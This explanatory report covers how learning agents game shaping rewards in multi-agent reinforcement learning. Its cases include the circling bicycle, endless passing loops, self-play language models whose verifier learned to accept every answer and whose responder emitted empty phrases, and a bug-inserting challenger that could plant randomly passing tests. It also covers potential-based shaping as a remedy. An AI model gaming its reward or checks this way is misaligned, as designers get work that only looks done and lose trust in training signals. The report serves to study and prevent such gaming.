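# How multiple learning agents game shaping rewards and penalties

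## What is a shaping term, and when is it being gamed?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, which may involve chance, such as turning left 70% of the time in a given state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. In many tasks the reward arrives only at the end, and an agent that starts by acting at random may hardly ever get there. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds a shaping term, a bonus or penalty for things that happen along the way.

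*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) writes the task reward as R and the shaping term as F. The agent trains on R + F, but its designer judges it on R alone, and a policy that scores well on R + F can score poorly on R. In the standard example (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal.

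### Several agents in one environment

The usual model for several agents is the stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each of N agents, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the actions of all the agents together. Each agent i has its own task reward R_i, which may depend on what the others do as well as on its own action. With shaping, agent i receives

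R_i + w·F_i

at each step, where F_i is its shaping term and w the weight of that term. The weight works as an exchange rate: at w = 0.1, ten units of the shaping term count for as much as one unit of task reward.

A single agent in a fixed environment has an optimal policy, but in a stochastic game each agent's optimal policy depends on the policies of the others. Theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. A game may have many equilibria, some much worse for the designer than others. Abboud and Gal (2026) warn in *ARMS* that a careless shaping term can change the optimal policy of a single agent or, when there are several agents, the set of Nash equilibria.

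### Bonuses, penalties and their purposes

Agents can collect a bonus repeatedly, so a badly designed one encourages them to overdo the rewarded behaviour. An agent can at best reduce a penalty to zero, either by giving up the harmful behaviour or by keeping the penalised event from registering. Many systems use both bonuses and penalties. In a game from *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025), agents have to spread out over a set of landmarks. The environment itself penalises collisions, and the designers add a bonus of 0.5 for every landmark with an agent on it, plus a further bonus for getting close to one.

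Shaping terms also differ in which agents receive them. *Stronger-MAS* (2025), which trains teams of language models, gives each model a weighted team reward plus its own local reward. In one configuration, every model earns the team reward when the team solves the task, and each earns its local reward whenever its own output has a valid format, so a model can earn the local reward with a well-formed but useless action. Agents that share one task reward can still have different shaping terms, as they may in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026). Both shared rewards and agent-specific terms carry risks. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, point to the "lazy agent" problem with joint rewards, where an agent can collect its share while its teammates do the work. Bahrpeyma warns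 that agent-specific terms may alter strategic incentives or encourage free-riding.

The purpose of a term matters more than its sign or which agents receive it. Some terms are meant only to speed up learning. In that case, the task reward already captures what the designer wants, and an ideal shaping term leads the agents to the same behaviour sooner. Gaming then shows up as a loss of task reward. Potential-based shaping suits this purpose because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

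Other terms are meant to change what the agents end up doing. For example, a designer might subtract points for collisions because the task reward, one point per delivery, doesn't account for them. This penalty is useful only if it changes the best policy. The designer also can't judge the agents by the task reward here, since agents that crash often may still make many deliveries. Their behaviour has to be compared with the intended objective, which includes both deliveries and safety, and the designer usually has no complete measure of that objective.

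### Cleanup and Harvest

Two small video games recur throughout the research on these questions. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out their rules. In both games, five agents move around a grid. Each agent sees only the 15 by 15 cells around itself and gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, while waste builds up in a river some distance away. At each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40 per cent of the river. The growth rate of apples falls linearly as waste accumulates and reaches zero when the river is saturated. Each episode starts with a saturated river, so the agents have no apples to eat until one of them cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps an agent away from the apples, so each agent does best by staying in the field while others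 clean.

In Harvest, the chance that an apple regrows depends on how many other apples hang within two moves of it. The chance per step is 0.05 with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. Reducing the neighbours from three to one raises the average wait for an apple to regrow from 20 steps to 200. If agents eat every apple in a patch, none grow back there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent does best in the short run by eating as fast as it can, but the group does badly if they all do this.

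In both games an agent can also fire a fining beam. A hit takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, while a miss takes nothing. Each hit therefore lowers the group's total reward by as much as 51 apples raise it. Wei and colleagues kept these payoffs, but other versions differ, so results from one version may not hold in another. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), cleaning also takes 1 from an agent's reward, and a hit from the penalty beam also removes the target for 25 steps. The beam in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) sends its target to a random starting place. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses seven agents, and the Harvest variant in *OpenSocialJax* (2026) has apples that ripen and rot.

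Hughes and colleagues used the games to test a shaping term that was supposed to change behaviour, a penalty on unequal rewards. For agent i with reward r_i it is

F_i = −(α/(N−1))·Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(N−1))·Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents j. The α part penalises an agent for being behind the others and the β part for being ahead. In the games, the researchers applied the formula to a running sum of each agent's recent rewards, in which older rewards fade. When all five agents in Cleanup carried the penalty for being ahead, two of them cleaned consistently, and the group earned more than ordinary learners did.

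The same formula can also reward an agent for making another worse off. In a constructed example with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, agent B has 10 points while A and three others have none. A's penalty for being behind is (5/4)·10 = 12.5. If A fines B, A falls to −1 and B to −40. A's reward with the penalties included rises from −12.5 to about −5.2, although the gap between the two agents has grown from 10 to 39 and the group's total has dropped from 10 to −41. Hughes and colleagues intended this sort of punishment as a deterrent, and a fine that stops B from stripping the orchard may make up for the loss. Whether A is gaming the term depends on what the designer wanted from it.

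### Two definitions of gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual informal definition of gaming: behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This is also called "reward hacking". The paper lists bad shaping as one cause. In its example, an agent in a boat-racing game received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

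Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward on which the agent trains. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can reduce the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values these at 1 and 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms.

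The proviso is essential because the harmless attic-and-bedroom proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing. This policy scores 0.5 on the proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0, but the owner values the random policy at 0.5 and cleaning only the kitchen at 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general case. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The visit counts of all stochastic policies fill a region with volume, so from a point inside it, a small move in any direction gives the counts of another stochastic policy. Unless one reward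 is trivial or the two values increase in exactly the same direction, some such move raises one value and lowers the other.

When a shaping term F is meant only to speed up learning, the true reward is R and the proxy is R + w·F. The pair is hackable if the term changes the ranking of policies without making them all rank equally. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts policies that no training run would plausibly find, and a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. Over a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist under a mild condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected to require that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line.

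The theorem covers a single agent. It also applies to one learning agent in a group if that agent sees the whole state and all the others keep fixed policies, because the agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. It does not carry over directly to a group of agents that all learn and choose their actions independently, because the proof requires a set of policies that has volume in the space of joint policies. In a given state, two independent agents with two actions each can vary only two probabilities, while distributions over their four pairs of actions have three dimensions, so the policies available to them form a surface with no volume in that space. A definition for groups must also specify which return counts as the true one. The natural choice is the designer's objective for the group, which need not equal any one agent's return.

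Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a more practical test in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind, and require only that proxy and true reward correlate over the situations that arise under it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

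One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human ones. The true reward is negative total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes under normal driving. When the autonomous cars were optimised for average speed, they blocked a highway on-ramp. Traffic on the highway flowed freely, but the cars on the ramp stood still, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380. For a shaping term, a natural base policy is the behaviour that the same agents learn at w = 0, as long as the correlation holds there. The agents are then gaming the term if they do worse on the intended objective with it than without it.

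### What changes when several agents learn

Each agent is part of the others' environment, and all of them change their policies as they learn. The same action in the same state therefore leads to different results early and late in training. A designer who checks a shaping term only against untrained agents hasn't checked it against the behaviour they will learn later.

A group can also reach rewards that none of its members could reach alone. In a constructed example, two warehouse robots can each deliver a parcel for a task reward of 1 or wait at a handover point for a task reward of 0. The designer regards meetings at the handover point as a sign of teamwork and sets F_i = 3 for each robot when both are there. At w = 0.2, each robot gets 0.6 from a meeting, and the only equilibrium is for both to deliver. At w = 0.5, each gets 1.5, and waiting together also becomes an equilibrium, because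 a robot that leaves to make a delivery drops from 1.5 to 1. If both wait, the number of deliveries falls from two to none. Both delivering is still an equilibrium, because a robot that goes to the handover point alone earns 0. A test that started with both robots delivering and changed one robot's behaviour at a time would therefore miss the problem.

Gaming by several learners follows three main patterns. In farming, agents repeat a cycle of behaviour that collects a bonus without advancing the task. In avoiding the trigger, they learn behaviour that never registers as the penalised event, while the underlying harm continues. In displacement, the harm moves from the behaviour that a penalty measures to other behaviour. In all three patterns, the agents may depend on each other, as the waiting robots do, or each exploit the same flaw separately.

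There is little direct evidence, so this report labels each case by the kind of evidence behind it. "Observed in training" means that researchers recorded the behaviour in several agents learning together under a reward with a shaping term, such as the cleaning under the inequality penalty. "Observed in a related setting" covers results from other settings, such as pricing algorithms, teams of language models and single agents like the boat. "Constructed" covers examples like the two warehouse robots, where the arithmetic shows that an incentive exists, but not whether learning agents would find it.

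## How do agents farm a shaping reward together?

A farming loop starts with a bonus for an event that can be easily reversed. For example, a warehouse robot that earns 0.1 for every parcel it puts on a shelf can repeatedly take the same parcel down and put it back, earning another 0.1 each time. The robot gains from this loop whenever a cycle earns more reward than spending the same time on the task. It can learn the loop without understanding its reward, because training makes a sequence of actions more likely if reward tends to follow it.

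A robot that earns 0.1 for each parcel it shelves can, on its own, repeat the reward only by taking the parcel down again. The designer can easily prevent this by subtracting 0.1 for each removal, so that a full cycle earns nothing. A second robot can defeat that remedy. Suppose its job is to load trucks, and it earns 0.1 for each parcel it takes off a shelf. If it drops the parcel on the floor instead of carrying it to a truck, the first robot can shelve it again, and each robot earns 0.1 per cycle. The first robot never removes a parcel, so it is never penalized. Either robot alone would soon run out of parcels to handle, so a designer who tested the two reward terms separately would find no loop. This example is hypothetical, but the loop requires only two terms that reward opposite changes to the same object.

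Some bonuses reward an event that takes two agents in the first place, such as a pass in football.

### A passing loop in football

In *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained teams in a simulated football game where the learning algorithm controls every player except the goalkeeper. In full games, their teams usually attacked by having one player dribble through and shoot while the others drew defenders away. The researchers wanted more passing, and their list of optional rewards includes +1 for a successful pass and −1 for a failed one.

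Consider a constructed version with a smaller, unconditional bonus. Every completed pass gives each player on the team 0.05, two players can complete a pass every 10 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If they pass back and forth for ever, starting now, the loop is worth

0.05·(1 + γ^10 + γ^20 + …) = 0.05/(1 − γ^10) ≈ 0.05/0.0956 ≈ 0.52

to each of them. The alternative is an attack in which one player dribbles for 50 steps and then has a 50% chance of a goal worth 1 to everyone on the team. The episode ends whether or not the shot goes in. The attack is worth 0.5·γ^50 ≈ 0.5·0.605 ≈ 0.30. Endless passing is also an equilibrium, since a player who breaks off to attack drops from 0.52 to 0.30.

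The value of the loop is proportional to the bonus, so at this discount factor passing and attacking are equally good at a bonus of about 0.029. Changing the discount factor moves both values at once:

| Discount factor | Endless passing at 0.05 per pass | One attack | Bonus at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.029 |
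| 0.995 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.019 |
| 0.999 | 5.02 | 0.48 | 0.005 |

The loop is very valuable when the discount factor is close to 1, because passes far in the future still count. When the discount factor is low, the goal is too far off to count for much, while the agents get the bonus for the first pass immediately. The break-even bonus peaks at about 0.033, near a discount factor of 0.98, so a bonus of 0.05 is unsafe at any discount factor in this example.

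The result depends heavily on whether the team can also pass on its way to goal. If it can, it collects about 0.21 in bonuses during the 50 steps, and the attack is worth 0.51, compared with 0.52 for the loop. The team then only has to choose at the end of the attack, between taking a shot worth 0.5 and continuing to pass. In this version, lowering the discount factor does help, because shooting is better when it is below about 0.9895.

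The comparison also depends on the attack ending the episode. Song and colleagues' short training drills stop when a team scores or the ball changes hands, but their full games run for 3,000 steps regardless of the score. If the team always got the ball back after an attack, attacking every 50 steps would be worth 0.30/(1 − 0.605) ≈ 0.77, which is more than the loop is worth.

Giving the bonus only to the player who makes the pass also removes each player's reason to keep the loop going. Each then receives the bonus every 20 steps instead of every 10. The player who passes first gets about 0.27 from the loop and the other gets about 0.25, so both would prefer the attack, which is worth 0.30 to each. The loop still gives the pair 0.52 in total, and the total bonus is the same size as before if it is counted once per pass.

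Opponents can break the loop as well. Suppose a failed pass costs 0.05, as in a scaled-down version of Song and colleagues' passing reward, and also loses the ball for good. If each pass succeeds with probability q, the loop is worth

0.05·(2q − 1)/(1 − q·γ^10)

At q = 0.9 this is 0.21, well below the value of the attack. The players have to complete about 94% of their passes before farming yields more reward than attacking. They might reach that rate against untrained opponents but not against trained ones, so a team could learn the loop early and abandon it later, or learn it only once its passing had become reliable.

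Song and colleagues used rewards for passing, possession and pressing to train teams with different styles, then continued training on goals alone so that the added rewards would not constrain the final behaviour. The pressing style shows that a shaping term can strongly affect a whole team's behaviour. The researchers penalised each player's distance from the ball in the five-a-side game, and during training all four outfield players learned to chase the ball together. This was not gaming, because the researchers wanted a team that pressed its opponents.

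A team can also look as if it is farming possession when it gets no bonus for it. In the five-a-side game, teams trained only on goals kept the ball without trying to advance. Song and colleagues attribute this to early training, in which the teams conceded goals and rarely found out how to score. If a team with a passing bonus had behaved this way, it would have been natural to blame the bonus. Telling whether the bonus or early training was responsible requires a comparison with the same agents trained without the bonus.

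### Early cases

The circling bicycle is the classic loop for a single agent. Randløv and Alstrøm did not penalise it for riding away from the goal, so it could reset the bonus by riding away. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell describe a similar case in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designers of a soccer-playing robot rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible, since a tiny movement was enough to reset the reward.

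Neither case needed a second learner. PolyWorld, which Larry Yaeger described in 1994, simulates a population of creatures that have small neural networks and eat, mate, fight and evolve. In one early version, parents lost no energy by having offspring, but other creatures could gain energy by eating the offspring. Some creatures evolved to stay in one place, mate and eat their young. A creature could not do this alone because it needed a mate to produce the food. PolyWorld is only a related setting, because the behavior came from evolution rather than reinforcement learning, and energy was a condition of survival rather than a shaping term.

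Stories like these tend to circulate by word of mouth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of which had never been formally documented. A designer who notices a farming loop usually changes the reward and publishes results from the corrected version. Published experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often loops occur during development.

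### Bonuses for cleaning in Cleanup

In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, agents have limited opportunity to farm a cleaning bonus because they can't add waste themselves. Waste keeps returning, so there is always more to clean. But once the river is clean, the whole group can collect only one bonus per new unit of waste, or about one every two steps in Hughes and colleagues' version, and every unit they remove helps the apples grow.

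Researchers have used a large cleaning bonus without bad results. *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020) used one to train groups that could cope with the game's dilemma, so that it could study a different question. One policy earned 1 for each unit of waste it cleaned, as much as for an apple, and another lost 1 for each unit. The trained groups collected close to the optimal number of apples, probably because the first policy kept the river clean while the second harvested. If every agent had earned as much from waste as from apples, the group might have cleaned too much and harvested too little.

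In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) used a much smaller bonus to speed up learning, giving 0.01 for cleaning and 1 for an apple. With one unit of waste every two steps, about 500 units arrive in an episode of 1,000 steps. Removing all of them would earn the group the same reward as five apples, so agents have little to gain from farming the bonus.

A third example comes from *Large Legislative Models* (2024), in which a language model adjusts the rewards of seven agents in a version of Cleanup where an apple is worth 0.1 and cleaning carries a penalty of 1. The model's prompt includes a history of three rounds in which the bonus for cleaning rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The agents clean about 22 times in the first round, 64 in the second and 108 in the third, while the harvest goes from about 17 apples each to 17 and then 19. That is 86 more cleanings for 14 more apples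 in total. These numbers may be illustrative rather than measured, and the bonus for apples also changes between rounds. Even the highest bonus only cancels the penalty for cleaning, so this isn't a farming loop. If the bonus were above 1, however, agents would gain from cleaning whether or not any apples grew, and the sign of this would be a sharp rise in cleaning with a flat harvest.

### Language models trained in paired roles

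The current cases come from language models that set and solve tasks for each other. With this kind of training, known as self-play, developers don't have to collect problems with known answers. One learner's reward also depends on another's output.

*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to improve how well models answer questions about long documents. A single model takes three roles. The questioner reads some of the documents and writes a question with a reference answer. The responder tries the question eight times. The verifier votes eight times on whether each attempt matches the reference answer, and the majority decides. All three roles share the same weights and are separate learners only in that each has its own reward, so SPELL is related to training several agents but is not an example of it.

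The questioner's reward depends on r, the share of the eight attempts that succeed. For a valid question it is

exp(−(r − 0.5)²/(2σ²)), with σ = 1/6,

unless r is 0 or 1, in which case the reward is 0. A question that the responder gets right half the time earns the full 1, and one that it gets right six times out of eight earns 0.32. The responder earns 1 if its output contains the reference answer or if the verifier's majority accepts it. Each vote by the verifier earns 1 if it agrees with the majority.

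In exploratory runs, agents in each role found a way to collect reward without doing useful work. Yang and colleagues describe these failures but do not report how often they happened.

The questioner kept asking the responder similar, trivial questions about the same document. Yang and colleagues write that it did so to maximise the responder's success rate. This does not fit the formula above, which gives no reward for a question that the responder always gets right, so the exploratory runs may have used a different reward. Yang and colleagues fixed this behaviour without changing the questioner's reward. They showed it new documents and up to three recent questions that the responder had solved, and told it to write something new and harder.

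An early scoring rule gave credit for any output that was a fragment of the reference answer, so the responder learned to produce short phrases such as "The answer is". The stricter rule requires the output to contain the whole reference answer.

The verifier's failure follows from its reward. A vote earns 1 for agreeing with the other votes, whether or not they are right, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict gets a perfect score. In the exploratory runs, errors built up until the verifier accepted every answer. The responder also gains from this, because an accepted answer earns 1 even if it is wrong. A verifier that rejected every answer would score just as well, but the responder would get credit only for answers that contained the reference answer. This difference may help explain why the verifier came to accept every answer rather than reject every answer, though Yang and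 colleagues did not test it.

To prevent this, they compare the verifier's majority with the simple text-matching rule and train the verifier mainly on questions where the two agree. When they removed this check from one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its average score on the long-document tests fell from 47.2 to 45.7. With an untrained verifier it scored 46.8, so training the verifier on its own votes was worse than not training it. Removing the questioner's memory of earlier questions lowered the score to 44.3 and made the difficulty of its questions erratic. These losses are moderate compared with the collapse in the exploratory runs, and the model scored only 38.2 without any of this training.

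In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that self-play systems often stop improving early or get worse, partly because the questions become less varied. One of the systems they examine, R-Zero, already subtracts a penalty for repetition from the questioner's reward. Yu and colleagues instead showed the questioner up to five examples written by people. An 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 49.9 before training reached 53.7 with R-Zero and 56.7 with their method. However, the solver in their system also trained on the human examples, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better questions.

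### The challenger's dominant strategy

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem extends beyond a few badly designed rewards. Its system trains one language model both as a challenger, which inserts bugs into real software, and as a solver, which tries to repair them. The challenger earns −1 for an invalid bug. For a valid bug, it earns −0.8 if every repair attempt fails and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the share of attempts (usually out of eight) that succeed.

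Harder bugs thus pay more, up to the point where nobody can fix them. The challenger can't aim for a success rate just above zero, because all eight attempts would then usually fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward for a valid bug is

R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8

where the last term reflects the risk that no attempt succeeds. The maximum lies at p = 1 − 8^(−1/7) ≈ 0.26, and is worth about 0.37. Wei and colleagues put the best success rate at around 0.2.

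Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently intelligent challenger has a dominant strategy, one that does best whatever the other players do, and that this strategy leaves the solver with nothing to learn. The challenger only has to write a test that passes at random with the ideal probability. The solver's repairs then have no effect on the result, so it can't learn from training which repairs were good. Requiring tests to give the same result every time would not be enough, because the test could compute a seemingly random result from the text of the code, with an exception for the original version.

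If the challenger can't change the tests, it can put the random failure into the program and scramble the code so that the solver can't find it. Wei and colleagues concede in a footnote that this version is not strictly dominant, because the solver could lower the challenger's reward by making the program worse, although it would gain nothing.

They also describe a "tunnel-vision" challenger that needs less freedom. It picks one kind of problem with adjustable difficulty, such as multiplying long numbers, and adds digits as the solver improves. It can also chain tasks together. If the solver succeeds at each of four independent tasks with probability 0.7, it completes all four with probability 0.7^4 ≈ 0.24, which is close to the challenger's ideal. The solver's progress uses up the challenger's bonus, but the challenger can easily renew it and keep farming by lengthening the chain until the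 success rate returns to its old level.

The argument assumes that the challenger can control the success rate regardless of what the solver does, and this system gives it some room to do so. The test files must come from the original software, and the system restores them before it judges a repair, so the challenger can't hide a random test there. But the challenger also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their results, and in principle it could put the randomness in either. The bug would still have to pass several automatic checks, which make this harder but don't rule it out. Enough tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail once the bug is in place, and undoing the change to any one file must make at least one failing test pass.

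This also requires that the solver stop learning, which clearly happens with a random test but less clearly with the tunnel-vision challenger. A solver that works out a general method for long multiplication, or runs a calculator, can handle numbers of any length, and the challenger then has to find a new kind of problem. Wei and colleagues say only that the solver "presumably" can't keep improving for ever. Even a solver stuck on one kind of problem may learn something about it, so the harm is that its training becomes too narrow.

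The weakest premise is that training would find such a strategy. Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent challenger might not design one if it lacked awareness of its own situation. Their runs showed no sign that learning had stopped, as the model gained 10.4 percentage points on one standard test of software repair and 7.8 on another over 150 training steps. The challenger did produce trivial one-line bugs when prompted only to insert a bug, and the solver learned least from these. But the bugs improved when the challenger was prompted to remove large pieces of code or restore old versions, which suggests that the prompt contributed more to the problem than the reward did.

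The argument extends to other rewards with a target success rate. SPELL's questioner earns the most reward when the responder succeeds on half its attempts, so in a constructed example it could write yes-or-no questions that the responder can only guess at. With eight guesses, the expected reward is about 0.68, the same as for a real question that the responder answers correctly half the time. One of SPELL's filters happens to help here. The responder first tries each question without the documents, and if it answers correctly, the questioner gets −0.5 instead of the usual reward. A guess succeeds half the time, so the expected reward drops to 0.5·0.68 − 0.5·0.5 ≈ 0.09. Real questions then have a much higher expected reward, provided that the responder can't answer them without the documents.

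Wei and colleagues recommend limiting how the challenger can pursue its reward, by having it work from a large and varied collection of real software and stay close to the strategy in its original instructions. They also tried a reward that ignored the success rate and gave 1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one. The resulting model was nearly as good. They suspect that a success rate measured over so few attempts is too noisy for the challenger to learn much from, which would also explain why the challenger never learned to exploit it. Rewarding only validity removes the incentive to hold the solver at a fixed success rate, but it gives the challenger no reason to prefer a difficult bug to a trivial one.

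## Can a shaping reward be built that cannot be farmed?

A farming loop is profitable because the agents return to an earlier state and keep the bonus they collected on the way. Potential-based shaping makes them give it back. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states, such as those closer to the goal. When the state changes from s to s′, the agent receives

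F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. A move to a state of higher potential usually earns a bonus, and the move back costs about as much.

Over an endless path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. After T steps, only γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γ^T·Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever the agents do after the start.

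Suppose a parcel has potential 0 on the floor, 1 on a trolley and 2 on a shelf, and γ is 0.9. Lifting it onto the trolley earns 0.9·1 − 0 = 0.9, moving it to the shelf earns 0.9·2 − 1 = 0.8, and dropping it from the shelf to the floor brings a penalty of 2. With discounting, one lap starting from the floor earns 0.9 + 0.9·0.8 − 0.81·2 = 0, and so does every later lap. If the parcel starts on the shelf, dropping it brings a penalty of 2 and the laps after that earn nothing, for a total of −2. Leaving it on the shelf forever brings a penalty of 0.2 per step, which with discounting also adds up to −2.

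This also stops the loop in which one robot shelves a parcel and another takes it down. F depends on the state, not on who changed it, so the first robot loses its bonus when the second removes the parcel. The second robot can have a different potential, and its shaping rewards will also cancel over the loop. No potential could produce the bonus in the passing loop, because the bonuses keep adding up even though two passes return the ball to the same player.

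Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a potential-based term to the reward never changes which policies are optimal for a single agent. They also proved that any other added term can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment to be safe. This doesn't mean that agents will farm every bonus that isn't potential-based.

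### The result for several agents

A group of agents generally has no single optimal policy for shaping to preserve. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a stochastic game unchanged, however many of the agents receive it.

If a sequence of states and actions gives agent i a return of U_i without shaping, it gives U_i − Φ_i(s₀) with shaping. So when the other agents' policies are held fixed, shaping changes agent i's return by the same amount whichever policy it chooses, and its best response stays the same. This holds for every agent, so the equilibria stay the same too.

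In the warehouse example, two robots could deliver parcels or wait together at a handover point, and a large enough bonus for each meeting made waiting an equilibrium. Suppose the designer instead assigns a potential of 5 to states in which both robots are at the handover point and 0 to all others. With a discount factor of 0.99, each robot earns 4.95 when they meet and loses 0.05 for every further step they stay. If they stay forever, the discounted losses exactly cancel the 4.95. A robot that leaves to make deliveries gains the full task reward for them, so waiting together is no longer an equilibrium.

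### Devlin and Kudenko's experiment

The agents may still settle on a different equilibrium from the one they would have reached without shaping. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives both agents 9, and a branch where each agent picks one of two actions. In the second branch, both get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Matching and taking the safe branch are both equilibria. Mismatching is not, because the first agent could get 9 by switching to the safe branch.

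The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and updates those estimates from experience. The researchers ran 100,000 episodes for each type of shaping and repeated the experiment 100 times. One set of potentials encouraged the agents to match by assigning 5 to the start, 10 to the coordination stage and 15 to a match. Another encouraged them to mismatch by assigning the 15 to a mismatch instead. All other states had a potential of 0. A further group of agents received ordinary bonuses of 5 for entering the start, 10 for the coordination stage and 30 for a mismatch.

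| Shaping | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match, 72% of the time |
| Potentials that encourage matching | To match, 100% of the time |
| Potentials that encourage mismatching | To take the safe branch |
| Ordinary bonuses that encourage mismatching | To mismatch |

The ordinary bonuses changed the best outcome. Excluding the starting bonus, which every path shares, a mismatch was now worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for the safe branch. The researchers observed this gaming in training, although they had designed the bonuses to cause it. With either set of potentials, every path collects the same total shaping reward, which is −5 if the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0.

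Potentials can still change what agents learn because they act like initial beliefs. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one whose value estimates start higher by Φ. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several learners. A single Q-learner that explores enough will eventually correct a bad initial belief. In a group, each agent's early behaviour affects what the others learn, and they may settle on an equilibrium before they correct the belief. Here, agents drawn to mismatching probably lost 10 so often that the first agent learned to avoid the coordination stage.

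Shaping also affected how quickly the agents learned. Agents with the bad potentials settled on the safe branch after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle. After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potentials were more likely to match than unshaped agents ever were.

It can be hard to tell in advance which potentials will help. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with a safe reward of 5 and only 500 episodes. Unshaped agents learned to match less than 10% of the time. Potentials that encouraged mismatching gave better average results than those that encouraged matching. Devlin attributes this to agents trying the coordination stage more often, where they could discover the benefit of matching. But the other potentials made that stage equally attractive, so this better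 explains why agents encouraged to mismatch did better than unshaped agents than why they did better than agents encouraged to match.

Devlin also tried potentials that changed at random throughout training and were often larger than the task rewards. The agents never settled on mismatching, even when the potentials favoured it. The cancellation still works as long as the amount subtracted when an agent leaves a state is the potential the state had when the agent arrived.

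### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem preserves bad equilibria along with good ones, and it doesn't guarantee that learning will reach an equilibrium. It also depends on several details that are easy to get wrong.

The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the agent. If the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and the agent's discount factor is 0.99, the agent in effect receives 0.01·Φ for every step it spends in a state. In the handover example, the robots would receive 0.05 per step for waiting together.

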